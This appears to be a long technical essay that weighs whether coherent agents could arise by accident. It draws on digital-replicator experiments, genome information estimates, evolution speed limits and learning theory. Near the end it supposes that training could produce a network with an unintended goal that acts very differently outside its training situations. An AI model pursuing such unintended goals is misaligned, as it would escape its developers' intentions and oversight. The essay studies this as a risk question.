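All 914 replicators in Avida contain the same three instructions, which allocate memory for the offspring, copy an instruction, and split off the copy. The designers of the language included these instructions in it. Adami and LaBar remark that replicators would be very easy to find if a single letter meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in".

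Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found both extremes. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte at the start of a tape copies itself onto the neighbouring tape, so this trivial form of replication has a functional information of no more than eight bits. Replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, the shortest replicator they could write has 60 bytes, or 480 bits. They designed a variant that allows one of 25 bytes, or 200 bits. In both SUBLEQ and the variant, a replicator often took over when they inserted it by hand, but none arose in billions of random executions.

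SUBLEQ can express any computation, so its poor record is not due to a lack of power. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) goes further. It constructs a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same local rule, and proves that no pattern in it can replicate in any non-trivial sense, so the probability of such replication is zero. Parts of the row can run any program, but each moving part marks the cells it leaves and halts if it enters another's territory.

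Even for a behaviour as simple as copying, then, the choice of reference machine may make a difference of hundreds of bits.

### Replication and problem-solving together

A replicator does nothing useful apart from copying itself. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) asked whether problem-solving could arise alongside self-replication. Their programs were tapes of 32 random bytes for the Z80, a real 8-bit processor. They divided 2^19 tapes into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to calculate, such as n² + n. A program that gave the right answer for three random inputs had up to a 100% chance of interacting with another, instead of 30%. The system never copied programs itself, so a program that solved its task still needed its own means of replicating.

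Over a million epochs, both abilities regularly arose from random bytes. The first replicators filled the whole tape with pairs of instructions that each copy two bytes. This left no room for anything else, and the number of solved tasks fell as these replicators spread. Later replicators used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a block of memory. They need only four specific bytes, and the other 28 can be anything. At least one in 2^32 random tapes therefore replicates under the conditions of the experiment, so the functional information is at most 32 bits, out of a possible 256.

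The language also affected the outcome here. When Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and two related instructions, replicators with a longer loop took over instead, but much more slowly. When there were no tasks to solve, these replicators had not finished taking over after ten million epochs.

To solve the harder polynomials, programs needed to build on solutions to simpler ones. Groups that never exchanged programs solved only linear polynomials. When the whole population worked on one task at a time, with 32 times as many programs per task, it solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks. When 5% of pairings were open to programs from any group, solutions to simple tasks spread and became the basis for solutions to quadratic and cubic ones. The researchers had chosen the tasks and rewarded correct answers, so these solutions came from selection and do not show how often randomly drawn programs solve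 polynomials.

The need to evolve replication also hindered the population, which solved more of the hard tasks in a comparison where the system copied programs automatically. Cicala and colleagues add that all their tasks were fairly simple and of one kind, and that 32 bytes leave little room for anything more complex.

### Random search for learning algorithms

A program that learns from data is closer to what people fear from AI than one that copies itself. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) searched for such programs among random combinations of basic mathematical operations. Each candidate has one part that sets up the memory, one that makes a prediction, and one that adjusts the memory after receiving the correct answer.

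Real and colleagues began with easy tasks, such as fitting a linear relationship between eight input numbers and one output. Random search found solutions only after the researchers simplified the problem. Even for a trivial task, good algorithms could be as rare as one in 10^12 programs, which corresponds to about 40 bits. The software tested up to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core, and at that speed a single core would take about three years to find one such algorithm.

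That is about 15 bits rarer than a replicator on a random BFF tape. The 40 bits cover only the learning algorithm, because the researchers supplied the outer program that presents the examples, runs the three parts in the right order and measures the error. A program that also had to do all this would be rarer.

Selection again did far better than random search. Real and colleagues started with empty programs, changed them at random and repeatedly copied the better ones. This produced small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and later produced algorithms that classified tiny images better than such a network. A five-day search on 1,000 cores at full speed covers about 4 × 10^12 programs, so if one program in 10^12 is a solution, random search would find only a handful.

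### Why the share levels off as programs grow

The Avida figures settle at around 24 bits, and a 2004 tutorial by Langdon gives a mathematical reason to expect a similar levelling off in other languages. Running a random program amounts to a random walk through the possible states of the computer's memory. After enough steps, the probability of each state settles at a fixed value. Above some threshold length, the share of programs that compute a given function also stays the same as programs get longer.

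However, the fixed share can be zero. One example is a computer whose memory is a single bit, with four equally likely instructions that set the bit to 0, set it to 1, flip it, or leave it alone. Once a program has used either of the first two, its output no longer depends on its input. Only one in 1,024 random programs of ten instructions uses neither. As programs get longer, the share that always output 0 and the share that always output 1 each approach half, and the share whose output depends on the input approaches zero.

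Langdon shows that almost all long random programs produce a constant on computers that can overwrite their inputs. This fits a result in *Convergence of Program Fitness Landscapes* (Langdon, 2003) that changing one instruction has no effect on almost all programs that run as a simple sequence. If the input is protected from overwriting, programs that compute useful functions can remain a fixed share of all programs as length increases. The length at which programs approach these limits varies and can grow exponentially with memory size, so the limits may matter little for programs of practical size.

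Langdon also tested the effect of length on a standard problem in which a simulated ant has to follow a twisting trail of 89 food pellets. The ant can move forward, turn, and check whether food is ahead. Finding a solution took 2.7 million evaluations for random programs of length 50 and 4.7 million for programs ten times as long, an increase of less than one bit.

At length 18, random search needed 400,000 evaluations, slightly fewer than the 450,000 for a standard method that breeds programs by selection. No programs similar to the shortest solutions perform nearly as well, so selection had little to guide it toward them. Selection therefore doesn't necessarily have the large advantage on every task that it had in AutoML-Zero.

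### From replicators to agents

None of these programs is an agent in the sense used in *Discovering Agents*, which requires that a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A BFF replicator would run the same loop even if copying destroyed it. Cicala and colleagues evolved programs under a penalty for long running times, and some of these stop early during a test and keep running during an interaction, because one memory register usually holds a different value in the two cases. But this response is a single fixed branch, and the programs don't estimate what either action would achieve.

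The ant comes closest to a coherent agent, since it reacts to food and ends up eating all of it. But Langdon points out that details of the problem, such as a grid that wraps around at the edges, let "dumb" programs score highly too. Random search finds any program that passes the test, and a narrow test doesn't distinguish a program that pursues food from a fixed routine that happens to suit one trail.

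Sampling also has a limited range, because N attempts are likely to find only behaviours that take up to about log2 N bits to specify. The largest count above, of nine-instruction Avida programs, covers 42 bits. As expected, everything these experiments found lies below about 40 bits, so the results give little evidence about how rare more complex behaviours are.

Nobody has sampled random programs to look for a general agent, and finding none would be only weak evidence for the reassuring argument. If a trillion random programs included no agent, one could conclude with 95% confidence that the functional information of agents is above 38 bits, but the argument requires it to be well above 400. The programs would also have to be long enough, and run for long enough, for a capable agent to show what it can do. Tapes of 64 bytes that run for a few thousand steps are too small and too brief.

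A BFF replicator has 25 bits of functional information out of 512, but this ratio cannot be scaled up to infer that a million-bit agent has only 50,000. The ratio is low for replicators because copying depends on only a few bytes and the rest of the tape hardly matters. It does not show how much of a capable agent's program could be changed without harm, and random sampling cannot measure this for programs of that size.

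## Biological estimates from genomes and evolution

Animals are the one known case in which copying errors and selection, without a designer, produced general agents. A dog can find its way through a city that none of its ancestors saw, and the instructions for building the dog fit inside a single cell. The length of those instructions gives a rough upper bound on the description length of one kind of agent, and the history of life shows how an undirected process produced that agent. We cannot infer from this one success how often such processes succeed, because there would be no observers where they failed.

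### The size of the human genome

Each base in DNA is one of four kinds, so it holds two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Zador (2019) rounds this up to a gigabyte in *A critique of pure learning*.

Much of this DNA could change without any noticeable effect on the person. Biologists estimate how much of it matters by looking for signs that selection has removed mutations. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) say in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that less than 15% of the human genome shows such signs. Rands and colleagues, whom they cite, put the share at 8.2%. At two bits per base pair, 15% of the genome is 116 megabytes and 8.2% is 64 megabytes.

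Even these figures may be too high, because different sequences can do the same job. In a gene, three bases take six bits to record, but they specify only one of 20 amino acids or a signal to stop, and a choice among 21 options takes 4.4 bits.

Repetition shortens the description too. Much of the genome consists of stretches that occur many times with small differences. Writing out a stretch of 300 bases in full takes 600 bits. If an earlier copy matches it at 90% of positions, a program can encode the location of that copy in about 32 bits, its length in about 9 and the differences in about 190, for a total of roughly 230 bits. But most repeats lie in DNA without detectable selection, so this saving largely overlaps with the previous one.

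The figures could also be too low. A trait such as height depends on thousands of positions in the genome, and selection on each may be too weak to detect. Hledík and colleagues think regions without detectable selection could together contain considerable information. They also note that much of the genome takes part in some biochemical process, though this doesn't mean selection has shaped it strongly.

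The raw size of an animal's genome is a poor measure of its abilities. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times larger than the human genome.

### What the genome describes

The human genome figure covers a whole body, including the liver and the immune system, so it overstates what the agent alone requires. But it also leaves a lot out. DNA does nothing without a cell to act as the reference machine that reads it, and a human embryo also needs a womb.

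The genome also leaves out most of what an adult knows. Some behaviour needs little experience, as Zador shows with deer mice. Closely related species dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. More often the genome supplies a framework that experience fills in. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, using brain cells that each respond to one place. The tendency to form such maps is innate, but their content depends on where the rat lives. Similarly, human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth but have to learn whose they are.

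The genome therefore describes a body and a learning system that needs an environment to develop in. Zador argues that training a neural network corresponds to both evolution and an animal's own learning, because the network usually starts with random weights. He therefore objects to comparing the genome to the code that sets up an untrained network, and training to childhood alone.

### The genomic bottleneck

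The human brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full list would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Because the genome cannot contain a wiring diagram of the brain, it has to contain rules for growing the brain. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is a short rule that specifies a grid of any size.

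Small animals don't face this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of all possible connections between them would take about 90,000 bits, a tiny part of its 200-million-bit genome.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether short rules can specify networks that perform difficult tasks, as well as simple grids that do little. They gave every neuron in a large network a binary label. A much smaller network, which represented the genome, took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, and used the small one to generate a new large network. After repeating this cycle hundreds of times, they measured how well the generated network performed before it received any training.

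| Task | Reduction in parameters | Score before training | Score of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. In the most compressed version, 613 numbers stood in for 636,010.

The method also worked for agents that learn from reward. In the video game BeamRider, a network of 3.3 million parameters played almost as well as a trained one after being compressed about 3,500-fold, and results for Space Invaders were similar. The network controlling a simulated cheetah, which earned reward for moving forward, was harder to compress. With a 4.9-fold reduction, the cheetah ran nearly as well on its first attempt as after training, and further compression lowered its performance modestly.

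Compression also changed how the cheetah moved. With uncompressed networks, it often learned to tumble or slide on its back, while with compressed ones it ran normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks adapted much faster, because they didn't have to unlearn tumbling or sliding.

These results show that a useful network can have a description length far smaller than its number of weights. However, the tasks were narrow, and the largest reduction was far smaller than the factor of 600,000 for the brain. The brain may not need so large a reduction, since the genome only has to specify a starting point for learning. Compression did not always help with new tasks. A network compressed on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights, but a network compressed on photographs transferred well to house numbers.

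Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent throughout, and each generation of networks inherited what the previous one had learned, which doesn't happen in natural evolution. Their experiment therefore shows that short descriptions of capable networks exist, but not how readily mutation and selection would produce them.

### Hoyle's aircraft and cumulative selection

If a human takes 64 megabytes to specify, the probability of drawing those bits at random is about one in 10^154,000,000. The astronomer Fred Hoyle used similar reasoning in the early 1980s to argue that life could not have started by chance on Earth. He compared the event to a tornado sweeping through a junkyard and assembling a Boeing 747. He and Chandra Wickramasinghe assumed that a cell needs about 2,000 enzymes and that each has a probability of one in 10^20 of arising at random, which gives a combined probability of one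 in 10^40,000, equivalent to about 133,000 bits.

The standard reply, which Richard Dawkins popularized in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), is that selection keeps each improvement, so evolution doesn't work by single draws. Critics say that arguments based on counting an AI's possible goals make Hoyle's mistake.

Suppose a design consists of 100 particular bits. If all of them have to be right at once, a random search takes about 2^100 tries on average, or 1.3 × 10^30. If each bit can be tested and kept separately, it takes two tries on average to get each one right, and 200 for the whole design. Between these extremes, the number of tries depends on how many bits have to be right before anything improves:

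| Bits that must be right together | Stages | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 5 | 5.2 million |
| 50 | 2 | 2.3 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

Mutation changes bits at random instead of fixing them one after another. But a process that flips one randomly chosen bit at a time and keeps only the improvements still needs only about 450 tries from a random start.

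In a process with selection, the total length of a design matters much less than the largest single step needed to reach it. This holds only if partial solutions are already useful, as an eye is when it can only tell light from dark. Hoyle's comparison with a Boeing 747, which cannot fly half-built, would be fair for any organ or program whose parts are useless until they are all in place.

Useful intermediate steps may not be enough either. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) distinguishes easy fitness landscapes from hard ones. On an easy landscape, a population reaches a local peak, a design that no single mutation can improve, in a moderate number of steps. On a hard one, the population can keep improving without reaching a peak in any realistic time. Some landscapes are hard even though they have no pair of mutations that are harmful separately but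 beneficial together.

Selection also can't begin until something copies itself, so the reply to Hoyle does not explain the first replicator, which has to arise by chance. In the digital experiments, this usually took between 17 and 28 bits of luck, but nobody knows the figure for the chemistry of the early Earth.

### Functional proteins among random sequences

Hoyle assumed his figure of one in 10^20. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, measured something similar in the laboratory. They made six trillion random proteins, each with 80 amino acids, and looked for any that bind to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Each protein remained attached to the RNA that encoded it, so the researchers could identify and copy the ones that bound.

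The search found four new proteins that appear unrelated to each other or to any known biological protein. Szostak estimates that about one in 10^11 random sequences binds ATP, which makes the functional information about 37 bits. Specifying all 80 amino acids would take 346 bits. As with digital replicators, working sequences are far more common than the length of any one of them would suggest.

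The estimate has some weaknesses. Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, points out that the proteins from the first eight rounds of selection seem to use their attached RNA to bind ATP. If so, fewer than one protein in 10^11 may be able to bind ATP without RNA. The best-studied protein also needs a high concentration of ATP to stay folded and dissolved, according to *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein*, which describes a further round of selection for stability. Many natural proteins don't have this limitation.

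The share of working sequences also depends on the distribution they are drawn from. *Comparison of the Frequency of Functional SH3 Domains* describes a search for variants of a natural protein component that bind to a target. The experimenters drew random segments from two sets of amino acids. The share of working sequences rose within three rounds of selection with one set, but had not risen after five rounds with the other.

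Binding to a molecule is also easier than speeding up a specific reaction, as an enzyme does, so the result does not directly refute Hoyle's assumption. In *Close to a miracle*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, Szostak says, "Getting function from randomness is hard." The biologist Andrei Lupas argues in the same article that function must have come before complexity, in chains too short to fold. On that view, early life never had to find a protein of 80 amino acids in one random draw.

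### How fast selection can add information

Selection avoids the improbable single draw but needs time. According to an argument that goes back to the geneticist Motoo Kimura, it is limited to a few bits per generation. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive, selection has kept one in eight, or three bits. Robert Worden argued in 1995 that this kind of limit applies to a whole species, however many members it has, and that the actual rate is typically a small fraction of a bit per generation.

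The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a population without sex gains at most about one bit per generation, but one with sex can gain about √G bits, where G is the genome size in bits. Mixing two parents' genes produces children whose numbers of good genes differ by roughly √G, so removing the worse half raises the average by about that much. With a genome of 100 million bits, the gain is around 10,000 bits per generation. Worden replied that the model assumes every good gene adds separately to fitness, which he considers unrealistic for any real organism.

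A similar disagreement arose over a well-known estimate of how much information a genome can keep. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, assumed that every harmful mutation eventually leads to one death, and that mammals can sustain about one bit of selection per generation. Copying introduces about one error per 100 million bases, so under these assumptions selection could protect only about 100 million bases. At two bits per base, the meaningful part of the human genome would have to fit in 25 megabytes.

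Yudkowsky then tested the argument with a simulation, which did not produce the expected result. A later summary on LessWrong explains that this happened because individuals with many harmful mutations are more likely to die, so one death can remove several mutations at once. If the least fit half of a randomly mating population dies in each generation, selection can remove about √N mutations when the average individual carries N. The amount of information a genome can sustain then grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so an error rate of one in 10^8 would allow around 10^16 bases, far more than the human genome has. Yudkowsky asked readers not to cite his calculation, but still thought that evolution has some speed limit.

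In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised an objection that applies to all such limits. If a programmer can fix at most K bits of a program and chance supplies the rest, the finished program in one sense contains only K bits of meaningful information. But if the chosen bits interact with the random ones, a reader may find that every bit has a function. A limit on the information that selection contributes therefore does not limit the organism's description length.

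Hledík and colleagues measure the information that selection adds to a genome by comparing the genomes that evolve under selection with those that would evolve without it. If selection fixes n positions and leaves the others random, it has added 2n bits. Their measure equals functional information when all working sequences are equally likely, both with selection and without it.

They prove that the gain per generation is at most

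k · N · C

where N is the size of the population, k is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction, and C measures in bits how much fitness varies between individuals. The early limits were about C alone, so the new one is higher by a factor of roughly N. Populations can approach it only when selection on each position is weak. Strong selection makes a good mutation spread quickly, but much of the variation in fitness then goes into the speed of the spread and adds nothing to the final result.

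With an effective population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03, the formula gives a maximum of 600 bits per generation. In a million generations, selection could in principle fill 10% of the human genome with information. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. How much information a genome can maintain is still an open problem. Their calculations suggest that the maximum often exceeds the size of the genome, so mutation isn't necessarily what keeps evolved designs small.

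These rates give very different limits on how much information selection could have added to the human line since it split from chimpanzees. The split happened about five million years ago, or around 250,000 generations at 20 years each. Selection could have added only about 31 kilobytes in that time at one bit per generation, or 19 megabytes at 600 bits. Either amount is small next to the 775 megabytes of the whole genome, because the common ancestor was already a capable agent.

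Reaching that ancestor took a vast number of trials. Zador attributes evolution's success to the experience of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Learning can take in information much faster than evolution. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that the resources needed to repair copying errors limit how quickly the genome can gain information from the environment, and that learning can overcome this limit. A child who memorises a page of 2,000 characters takes in about 2,000 bits, even at only one bit per character. That is more than three times what selection adds per generation in the 600-bit example.

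## Theory of learned programs and why they are not random draws

Most of the information in a trained neural network comes from its training data. The training script is a program that outputs the weights, so the shortest description of the weights can be no longer than the script plus everything it reads.

### The description length of trained weights

Let w be the weights at the end of training. A program that contains the training code, the data and the random seed can repeat the training and print w, so

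K(w) ≤ |code| + |data| + |seed| + c

where the vertical bars stand for length in bits. The seed is a number from which the computer generates all the "random" choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The constant c covers the instructions that join the parts together. If the data are already given, the description is much shorter:

K(w | data) ≤ |code| + |seed| + c

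A network of 8 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 1.28 × 10^11 bits, or 16 gigabytes. A 10-kilobyte training script has 80,000 bits, and a seed may have 64. Given the training data, about 80,064 bits are therefore enough to describe the network, and the file contains about 1.6 million times as many. This figure leaves out the software libraries that the script calls, because they count as part of the reference machine. If they had to be included and took up a gigabyte, the description would still be about a sixteenth as long as the file.

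The bound is of little use if the data isn't given, because the description must then include it. Ten trillion characters of training text take up 8 × 10^13 bits, over 600 times as much as the weights, so the weight file itself is a much shorter description. If that file could be compressed to 10 billion bits at best, all but about 80,000 of those bits would be information that the weights share with the data. The script specifies how to adjust the weights but contains no French grammar or chemistry, which the weights get from the data.

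The second bound holds only if the hardware gives identical results each time. Computers round numbers, so the sum of three numbers can depend on which two the machine adds first. Processors that work in parallel may add them in a different order in each run. Over a long training run, tiny differences can grow until the final weights diverge substantially. An exact description would then have to record the order of the additions or correct its effects. If the network also learns from conversations with people or from live websites, their responses count as data too.

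### Why the short description does not give a probability

Putting the 80,000 bits into step 2 of the argument gives one in 10^24,000, which is the chance that coin tosses would produce this particular script. It is not the chance of getting the network, because people write training scripts, usually by adapting earlier ones, and correct them until they work. Once a working script exists, anyone with the data and enough computing power can run it and get a trained network.

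The seed is arbitrary, and each 64-bit seed has a probability of 2^-64. A behaviour may be more probable than any single seed, because many seeds may lead to networks that behave alike. To find its probability, one would need to know what share of seeds produce it and, more broadly, what share of the scripts and datasets that developers might use. If one run in eight produces the behaviour, its functional information is three bits, regardless of how many weights the network has.

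### Gradient descent and blind search

Training can find a network that random guessing never would, because each step adjusts the weights in a direction that reduces the error. Suppose a task requires 1,000 weights to be within 0.01 of their target values, and each weight can be anywhere between -1 and 1. A random guess gets one weight right about once in 100 tries, so it gets all 1,000 right about once in 10^2,000 tries.

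Now let the error be the sum of the squared distances from the targets. The slope of this error for a weight w with target t is 2(w - t). If each step subtracts a quarter of this slope from each weight, every distance halves. No distance is greater than 2 at the start, so all are below 0.01 after eight steps. Eight steps would still be enough with twice as many weights.

Cumulative selection, as in biological evolution, also builds on partial success, but each trial only shows whether one variant is better. The gradient gives the direction in which to adjust every weight at once, and calculating it takes only a few times as much computation as running the network.

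Gradient descent needs the error to change smoothly with the weights, and it needs partial solutions to do better than none. Predicting text meets the second condition well, since a network that has learned only that "u" usually follows "q" already predicts slightly better than chance. Real networks have complicated error surfaces, and no general theorem guarantees that gradient descent will reach a good network instead of getting stuck. Experiments show that it often does reach one.

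Following the slope of the error fails to find cryptographic keys, for example. With a good cipher, decrypting a message produces gibberish unless all 128 bits of the key are right, even if 127 of them are. The error is about the same for every wrong key, so the slope gives no useful direction, and the search falls back on guessing among 2^128 keys.

Gradient descent also fails to learn parity functions. One such function takes 100 bits and outputs 1 if a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Knowing all but one of the positions in the subset doesn't help predict the output, because the missing bit reverses it half the time.

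There are 2^100 possible subsets, and the parities of any two agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. With squared error, the secret subset affects the slope for a weight only through the correlation between the correct answers and the network's sensitivity to that weight. The squared correlations between this sensitivity and all 2^100 parities add up to at most 1, so for a typical subset the correlation is at most about 2^-50, or one part in 10^15. Distinguishing a correlation that small from noise would take about 2^100 examples.

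Yet the secret subset takes only 100 bits to specify, and an ordinary method for solving simultaneous equations can find it from little more than 100 examples. A program's short description therefore does not guarantee that gradient descent will find it.

In training, as in evolution, a behaviour has to arise by luck if it brings no benefit until it is complete. Coherent agency probably brings some benefit before then. In many games, for example, looking two moves ahead wins more often than looking one move ahead, so a crude planner would earn some reward and training could improve it.

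### No Free Lunch

The best known of the theorems that seem to show learning cannot work is David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorem of 1996. Suppose there are 1,024 possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of 1,000 of them. If every labelling of the 1,024 inputs was equally likely to begin with, the 2^24 possible combinations of the remaining 24 labels are still equally likely, so any method of guessing gets 12 of the 24 right on average.

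According to the theorem, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible problems of this kind. A related theorem, which does not average over problems, shows that every learner has some task on which it will probably do badly, although another learner would do it perfectly.

The crucial assumption in Wolpert's version is that all labellings are equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, point out that this amounts to assuming data with no pattern to learn, because almost all random labellings are incompressible. Real data are different, and a trained network can itself demonstrate this. If the network gives the correct label y of each input x a probability p(y|x), then

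K(labels | inputs) ≤ Σ -log2 p(y|x) + K(p) + 2 log2 K(p) + c

The sum is the number of bits needed to correct the network's predictions, and K(p) is the description length of the network. Suppose 50,000 pictures fall into ten equally common categories. Writing out the labels takes about 166,000 bits. A network with a description of 50,000 bits that gives every correct label a probability of 90% would reduce this to about 58,000 bits, including the network's description. The chance that random labels could be compressed this far is about 2^-108,000.

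When Goldblum and colleagues did this with real networks on image and tabular datasets, they could reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were random.

Each kind of problem might still need its own specially designed learner. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by converting tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on links, into images and training image-recognition networks on them. The networks learned to predict the labels even though the tables had no spatial layout for them to use. Even language models with random, untrained weights gave higher probability to simple continuations of number sequences. Simple patterns seem to be common enough across different subjects for a single type of network to learn many of them.

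The No Free Lunch theorem assumes that labels are as random as coin tosses, and the argument against accidental agents assumes the same about the agent's program. Neither assumption describes a network trained on real data.

### A proof about finding human-like programs

A more recent theorem deals directly with the search for a program of limited length. In 2024 the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. She has perfect samples of how people behave in different situations and may use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program A of at most K bits that satisfies

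Pr[A(s) is human-like] ≥ chance + ε(n)

for a random situation s described in n bits. The margin ε(n) can be very small, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. She need not succeed every time either, and her probability of success can shrink in the same way.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the case's size. Their proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which consists of examples of n-bit inputs with one-bit answers. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program of at most k bits always gives the right answer or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which is true.

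A fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. One could run the method on the examples several times, test the resulting programs on new examples, and see whether any beats chance. But in 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so Dr. Ingenia's problem is intractable too.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call current systems "decoys" and argue that these seem human-like only because the tests are not rigorous enough.

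In the scenario, the examples come from human behaviour, but the proof lets them come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that this gap invalidates the conclusion. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof also covers sources without such structure, including cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their inputs in a way that is impractical to reverse. It therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn from every source, which computer scientists already knew.

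Guerzhoy also observes that the same proof would apply to recognising objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that neural networks have learned to classify, and even to the trivial task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint. Since both tasks are feasible, the proof cannot show that any particular task is infeasible.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including a hash function, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They would need pen and paper, and if their written steps are in the data, learning may become easier. He grants that no method could predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key as long as the message, but he does not find this an interesting limit on AI. He also says that he has not proved that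 human-like AI is learnable.

In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, Guerzhoy (2026) finds that many doubts about language models come down to the claim that they could not learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data. He also argues from physics that if producing beings with human-level language is computationally intractable, then their appearance on Earth was exponentially unlikely, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. He thinks it more reasonable to doubt the conjecture.

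This argument is less convincing as a reply to van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about learning from samples of human behaviour, and evolution had no such samples. Guerzhoy also acknowledges that the unlikely event might have happened. His objection about the source of the examples is much stronger and does not depend on how humans arose.

Even a successful repair would give little support to the claim that agents do not arise by accident, because an agent can pursue a goal coherently without matching human behavior in every situation.

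### Why a short rule that fits is unlikely to be lucky

Counting programs can also help explain why learning works. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in a share q of all cases. The probability that it is still right on n randomly chosen examples is (1 - q)^n. Since there are fewer than 2^(m+1) rules with descriptions of up to m bits, the probability that any of them with an error rate of q or more fits every example is at most

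2^(m+1) · (1 - q)^n

For rules of up to 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and an error rate of 1%, this comes to about 2^-449. If training finds such a rule that fits all the examples, the rule will almost certainly be right in more than 99% of new cases of the same kind. With only 10,000 examples, the formula gives a number far greater than 1, so there is no such guarantee.

Computer scientists call such results Occam bounds, after the principle of preferring simple explanations. Goldblum and colleagues use a version that allows some mistakes in training. With probability at least 1 - δ,

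true error ≤ training error + √((K · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the description length of the trained network. The number of weights does not appear in the formula. If a network has a description of 100,000 bits and has learned from a million examples, its true error is at most about 19 percentage points above its training error. If the only known description of an 8-billion-weight network is the full file, the bound guarantees nothing with fewer than about 44 billion examples.

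The 80,064 bits cannot be used here because they are the length given the training data, and the proof requires a list of rules fixed before anyone sees the examples. For example, a program that looks up the training examples and answers 0 to everything else has a very short description given the data and fits them perfectly, but it has learned nothing that applies to new cases. For fine-tuning, if the new examples are independent of the earlier data, one can treat the pretrained network as given, and only the description length of the changes matters.

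The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that, despite its name, the proof of the Occam bound depends only on how few simple rules there are, not on their simplicity. He numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m up to n. This leaves roughly n / ln n rules, most of which are enormous programs. If one of them fits all n examples, the same calculation shows that it will probably predict well.

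His example doesn't quite work if length means the shortest description, because "rule number m^(m^m)" is a short description. But we could instead list 1,000 rules of a million random bits each before seeing any data. If one of them fitted 100,000 examples, we should trust it at least as much as the 1,000-bit rule.

In practice, probably none of the random rules would fit. Short rules are useful because some of them do fit real data, which is a fact about the world that counting cannot establish. Shalizi also warns that a model can predict well without being true. A model known to be wrong can predict better than the correct one if the correct one would need too much data to fit.

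### The same bound for every outcome

Given the data, the bound of 80,064 bits applies to every network the script could produce. Suppose one seed produced a network that answers questions and pursues no goal, while another produced a coherent agent with a goal that nobody intended. Both would have descriptions within the bound, so the bound gives no reason to think the agent less likely.

An Occam bound may not distinguish between the two networks either. If they fit the training examples equally well and have descriptions of similar length, the bound gives both the same guarantee for new examples of the same kind. It gives no guarantee about situations unlike those in training, where the agent's goal might lead it to act very differently.

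Step 4 of the argument, that accident does not produce coherent agents, therefore does not follow when the accident is an unintended result of training. All these theorems are consistent with an unwanted agent appearing in nearly every run or in none. How often one appears depends on which networks training tends to find among the many that fit the data.

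## Measurements of the description length of trained networks

Researchers have measured how many bits it takes to describe a trained network. They have also compared trained networks with random networks that fit the same data, to see which networks training favours.

### File size and compression

The simplest measure is the size of the file that stores the weights. The network's description length is at most the size of this file plus the size of the code that runs the network. A general-purpose compression program may lower this total somewhat without changing any weight.

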